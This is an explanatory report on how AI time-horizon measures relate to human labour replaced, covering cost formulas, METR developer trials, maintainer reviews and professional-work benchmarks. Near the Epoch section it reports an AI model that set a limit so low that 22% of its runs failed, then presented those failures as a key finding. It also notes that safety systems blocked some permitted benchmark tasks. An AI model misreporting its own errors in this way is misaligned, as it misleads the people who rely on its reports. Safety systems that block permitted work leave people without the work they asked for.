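The choice of curve can matter far more than a constant error in the times. Kwa notes that changing a single setting in the AI Futures timelines model, which controls how growth accelerates, can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Moss, by contrast, found that changing the level of the horizons moved forecasts by no more than about a year. Timing people on a few of the longest tasks would do more to distinguish the curves than timing the short ones again, because the curves differ most in what they imply about the newest and strongest systems.

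## From hours of human work to labour replaced

Even if METR had timed the right people and every task length were correct, an employer couldn't assume that an AI system with an eight-hour time horizon would replace eight hours of paid work. Someone may have to write the system's instructions, then check and repair its work, and the task may be only a small part of somebody's job.

### Substitution and assistance

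Labour substitution differs from assistance, in which a person still does the work but uses AI for some of it. AI has replaced nearly all of the labour if it fixes a bug overnight and a maintainer accepts the fix after a quick look. When a developer spends a morning asking for suggestions, testing them and rewriting the results, AI has assisted, and it may have saved the developer hours or no time at all.

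Assistance can still reduce the number of people an employer needs. If ten engineers each become 25% more productive, eight of them can produce what ten did before. The employer might let two go, or keep all ten and build more software. AI can replace labour this way without completing any task alone, so the share of tasks it can do alone is a poor guide to the share of labour it replaces.

METR measures its horizon on AI systems working alone. In his January 2026 post for METR, Thomas Kwa describes it as the serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate, but warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A system might need help ten times during a project, for 30 minutes each time, which takes five hours of a person's time. A better system might need help only five times but get stuck on harder problems that take an hour each, so the person would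 still spend five hours helping.

Kwa says that to convert a horizon into time saved, researchers would need to know how long people working with AI spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves. These times would depend on both the length of the task and the system's horizon. Researchers could get the data from screen recordings or coding tool logs, but not from tests in which AI works alone.

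METR's tasks also involve no back-and-forth with a person, while most projects that last months require collaboration. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a system could do a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or that it could do the whole job independently. METR has no tasks that could distinguish between the two.

### Jobs are bundles of tasks

In one week, an engineer at the online shop that charged customers twice might write a one-off sales report, change the payment program, and agree on a new file format with the bank. A mistake in the report does little harm if the manager can see that the totals are wrong. A mistake in the payment program could go unnoticed for weeks and cost a lot of money. No program could score the agreement with the bank, and the bank may want to deal with somebody who has the authority to make promises.

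If an AI system can do two of these three jobs, the employer still needs someone to do the third, and that person may also have to check the other two. The system therefore hasn't necessarily replaced two-thirds of the engineer. METR similarly explains on its results page that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because most involve working with other people and have goals that no algorithm can score.

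AI abilities are also uneven across the parts of a job. A software engineer may have to write code and also test a web page by clicking through it. In January, Kwa estimated that horizons for visual computer use, such as finding and clicking the right button on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. At that ratio, a system with a 40-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour on visual ones.

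Kwa has modelled how faster coding affects a researcher's total output in a July note for METR (2026). The model divides a researcher's fixed working time into coding and everything else. If the researcher always divides the time in the best way, output rises by a factor of

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes coding. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more code can make up for less of the other work. When σ is 0, the researcher needs code and the other work in fixed proportions. When σ is 1, the formula becomes U = g^β.

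Suppose coding took 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast:

| σ | Increase in total output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 4.6 times |

In the top row, even instant coding would raise output to only 1.7 times its current level, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. In the bottom row, the researcher gains much more because they can replace careful thought with many quick experiments. Kwa tests a range of values because nobody knows which is right for AI research.

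Company reports of how much code AI helps them write don't directly measure how much labour it replaces. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues that this implies coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. That gain is large but much smaller than eightfold, and it measures how much a researcher produces rather than how many researchers AI has replaced.

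### What one repair costs

Whether using AI saves money on a task can depend on which human it is compared with. In METR's experiment on its own code, one repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. At METR's figure of $143.61 an hour for an engineer's time, the repair costs about $12 for the maintainer and $194 for the contractor.

Suppose an AI run costs $19, which is 10% of the contractor's bill but 1.6 times what the maintainer costs. Someone also has to review the result, which adds another $8 at the average of 3.5 minutes METR's maintainers took to review a solution.

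If the AI system's repair is unacceptable, the employer has to pay a person to do the job after all. The expected cost of trying AI first is therefore

a + r + (1 − p)H

where a is the cost of the AI run, r is the cost of the review, p is the probability that the result is acceptable, and H is the cost of having a person do the job. Trying AI first saves money when p is greater than (a + r)/H.

| | Compared with the maintainer | Compared with the contractor |
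|---|---|---|
| A person does the repair | $12 | $194 |
| AI tries first and always succeeds | $28 | $28 |
| AI tries first and succeeds half the time | $34 | $125 |
| Success rate needed to save money | Impossible | 14% |

An AI system with a 50% success rate would save about a third of the contractor's cost but nearly triple the maintainer's. A system with a 100% success rate would still cost more than twice as much as the maintainer.

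Even if the AI system cost nothing to run, it would have to succeed 70% of the time to beat the maintainer, because reviewing its work takes 3.5 minutes and the maintainer could do the repair in five. If a colleague also had to review the maintainer's own repair, the required success rate would drop to 41%.

This formula leaves out several things that matter on larger jobs. Someone may have to spend time writing instructions, a person may be able to repair a bad result instead of starting again, and a reviewer may miss a mistake. Including these gives an expected cost of

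w + a + r + (1 − p)[(1 − m)F + mD]

Here w is the cost of writing the instructions, and m is the probability that the reviewer misses a fault when there is one. F is the cost of fixing or redoing work that the reviewer rejects, and D is the damage from a fault that gets through.

Suppose the employer would otherwise hire the contractor, the instructions already exist, reviewers miss one faulty result in ten, and rejected work has to be redone from scratch. AI then saves money once it succeeds about 40% of the time if a missed fault costs $1,000, but it has to succeed about 98% of the time if a missed fault costs $80,000. The 98% figure assumes that the contractor never makes such a mistake, so the real threshold would be somewhat lower. Both jobs could take the same person 81 minutes, so Kwa's remark that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more doesn't depend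 on those tasks being long.

### Work that passes the tests

A program checks whether an AI system has passed one of METR's tasks, but p in these formulas is the probability that the employer can use the result. In August 2025, METR compared these two standards on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The original maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours.

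METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour. Its code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, roughly what the horizon would suggest for work of this length. METR staff then examined 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four included too few tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting problems or similar faults, and one didn't do what the issue asked.

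METR's reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each pull request ready to merge, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. The 42-minute average is 36 minutes less than the original 1.3 hours. A system can therefore save labour even if its work is never acceptable as it stands, because finishing that work may take less time than starting from nothing. In the formula, this is the case where p is zero but F is smaller than H.

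This comparison also avoids the problem of using outsiders' times, since the 1.3 hours is how long people who knew the code took. But the 42 minutes is a very rough estimate. The reviewers weren't the original maintainers, and they could compare each pull request with the finished human solution. A developer without that solution would need extra time to find out what was wrong, which could use up much of the saving.

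METR (2026) ran a larger review in March with four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR also included 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, to see how consistent the maintainers were. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean the work is bad.

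METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. Even so, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. The adjusted approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. Approval rates also seemed to improve about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but that result changed when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

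If maintainers accepted half of the passing solutions at every task length, a model would have to pass the tests every time for them to accept half of its work. The model might then have no 50% horizon by the maintainers' standard, however long its horizon was by the tests. The share they accept probably varies with task length, though, and METR's own tasks use different tests from SWE-bench Verified.

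The review gave each model one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompts or a chance to revise could fix many of the faults, especially poor style. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and most of its improvement over the previous model was in code quality. Current models may therefore do considerably better.

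Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked failed solutions for this and found a wrongly rejected one for only 1 of 27 issues. At least on these projects, the tests rejected good solutions much less often than they passed ones that maintainers didn't want.

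### Developers with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial measured the effect of AI assistance directly by timing developers on their own work. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their completion times by 24%. With AI, they took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

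The slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025. It still helps in interpreting the horizon, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already complete about half of METR's one-hour tasks by itself. The two results are compatible because METR had compared the model with outsiders on self-contained tasks, while the developers in the trial knew their code well and had to meet their projects' standards. Work that would have saved an outsider an hour could easily take these developers longer to check and repair than it saved them.

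METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, including ten from the original trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
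| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include no change, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case METR made them do the work without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept that risk.

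Suppose AI saves 70% of the time on tasks that make up 40% of a developer's hours, and 10% of the time on the rest. The saving across all their hours is 34%. If the developer submits only tasks of the second kind, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

Some developers failed to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while waiting, so they didn't know how much time to record for each task. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than the trial found. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and says the data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. That seems likely given what developers were willing to give up to keep using AI, but the measured times alone are weak evidence for it.

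METR's November pilot, which used a fixed task, avoided some of these problems. Participants couldn't choose their task, and nobody had to work without AI. Those using Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as those using Opus 4.6. This comparison counts only the hours a person was actively working, so an agent could keep running without adding to the total.

The 1.8 compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much time either would save over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 saved no time on this task, Fable 5 would make people 1.8 times as fast as they are without AI, but if Opus 4.6 already doubled their speed, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. Speeding up a training script is also a single task with an unusually clear score, so it can't represent a whole job.

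### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the 2025 forecasts show that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that technical workers typically said AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They thought it had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's original trial, which found that AI was slowing experienced developers down. Both findings could be right, since the survey covered different people and a wider range of work, but METR also has doubts about the size of the reported gains.

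People had good reason to report a larger gain in speed than in value. AI makes some tasks so quick that people start doing tasks they would never have bothered with before. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and on the value they produce. For example, an engineer who used to spend an hour a week making one chart might use AI to make ten in that hour, which is ten times as fast. But if one chart was enough and the other nine are only slightly useful, the 54 minutes that AI saved on the first chart have gone into work of little value. Adding up the time a person would have needed to make all ten charts gives ten hours, but nobody would have paid for most of those hours.

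The same problem affects any attempt to add up human completion times across everything AI produces. A horizon measures the length of the tasks AI can do, but the labour AI replaces depends on how many of those tasks an employer would have paid somebody to do.

### Starting from professionals' own work

Several benchmarks use the work of people who do the job for a living as their baseline, rather than the time a hired outsider takes. The comparison in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) includes OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created.

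GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation wrote the tasks, which take professionals about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI system's work with a professional's, without relying on how long the work took. The score is the share of tasks on which these experts prefer the AI system's work or call it a tie. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

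A 74% score doesn't mean that AI could replace 74% of the labour. Work that beats the professional's version can still need changes before a client accepts it, and work that loses can still be good enough. The instructions also include all the necessary information or where to find it, and no client changes their mind after seeing a draft.

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, so it comes closer to measuring labour substitution. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI system's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The freelancers reported an average of 29 hours per project. Nobody timed the work, but the reported hours correlate well with what the freelancers earned.

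Scores on the index are much lower. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index came out less than eight months earlier. (The Decoder gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%.) The average project cost $600, so a client who tried AI first would save money on average only if the AI run and the review together cost less than about $95 (15.8% of $600). This assumes that success doesn't depend on a project's price and that failed attempts are worthless.

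Hours are also an awkward unit for labour because their price varies so much. The freelancers earned $600 for 29 hours, or about $21 an hour, which is a seventh of METR's figure for an engineer. Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than an entire freelance project. Using AI to replace those two hours might therefore save more money than using it to replace the freelancer's 29.

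Most of the projects in Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* involve work such as animation, product design and video, because judges have to be able to assess the results by looking at them. The index includes software development among its 23 fields, but a low score on 3D models is weak evidence about whether AI can maintain a payment system.

Epoch AI doesn't use durations when it tests AI on its own work. Its staff mark the output against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's. Hong and colleagues count even the best models' score of 65% in the October round as a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise work of that quality. They also warn that the models may have met the easier requirements. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't produce an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was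 testing. Someone who trusted the report could waste far more time than they had saved by having the model run the experiment.

In one small case, AI has replaced human labour. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the standard for employees, but Hong found that two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. An employer could reasonably use AI for that work instead of hiring a contractor, unless they needed the quality expected of an employee.

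| Measure | Source of tasks | Standard for success | Average human time | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Written by professionals | As good as a professional's work | 7 hours | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | As good as the freelancer's work | 29 hours | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Epoch's own work | Regular work at Epoch | Acceptable from an employee | Not used | No tasks at this standard (November 2026) |

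Different dates don't explain most of the gap between 74% and 15.8%, because when the best GDPval score was 74%, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take longer than GDPval's tasks and need more visual work, and Brand and Burnham suspect that the software available to the AI systems also held them back. Neither percentage measures the share of all professional work that AI can do.

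Estimates of how much work AI can do also depend on which jobs a benchmark covers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks like GDPval shouldn't choose fields by their share of the economy, because advanced AI will be far more useful in some fields than in others. Its benchmark, GDPx, has 206 specialist tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, though both lose points because their safety systems block some tasks. The low scores leave room to compare future models, but a benchmark that concentrates on the hardest specialist work will underestimate how much ordinary work AI can do.

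Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to make AI more useful as an assistant than as a full replacement for a worker. Even if AI scored perfectly on both, people would still have to plan the work, hand it over and check the results. Checking could become a larger part of their jobs as AI does more of the rest.

### What employment figures could show

If AI is replacing labour on a large scale, it should eventually affect how many people employers hire. But we can't yet use total employment to test whether METR's hours are the right ones, because the same saving in labour can either increase or reduce the number of jobs.

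Suppose AI halves the paid hours needed for each piece of software, and prices fall by half as well. Customers will probably buy more software. If the amount they buy depends on the price with a constant elasticity ε, total hours of work change by a factor of

2^(ε−1)

Total hours fall by 29% with an elasticity of 0.5, stay the same with an elasticity of 1, and rise by 41% with an elasticity of 1.5. In all three cases, AI has replaced half of the labour in each piece of software. The number of programming jobs can therefore stay stable while AI replaces much of the labour, and a fall could also come from weak demand, higher interest rates or employers who expect more from AI than it can do.

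Figures for different groups of workers would be more informative than totals. Fortune (2026) reports that companies using AI are more likely to automate routine tasks and roles they once left for entry-level staff. If outsiders' times are a better guide than insiders' times to what AI can replace, spending on contractors for small, self-contained repairs should also fall before employers need fewer long-serving maintainers. To test this, researchers would need records of who did each kind of work and how many hours it took, before and after a company adopted AI. They would also have to account for companies attempting more work once it becomes cheaper.

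AI companies probably have some of the best records, since they use the newest systems heavily and can see what their staff do with them. But they have commercial reasons to keep those records private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.
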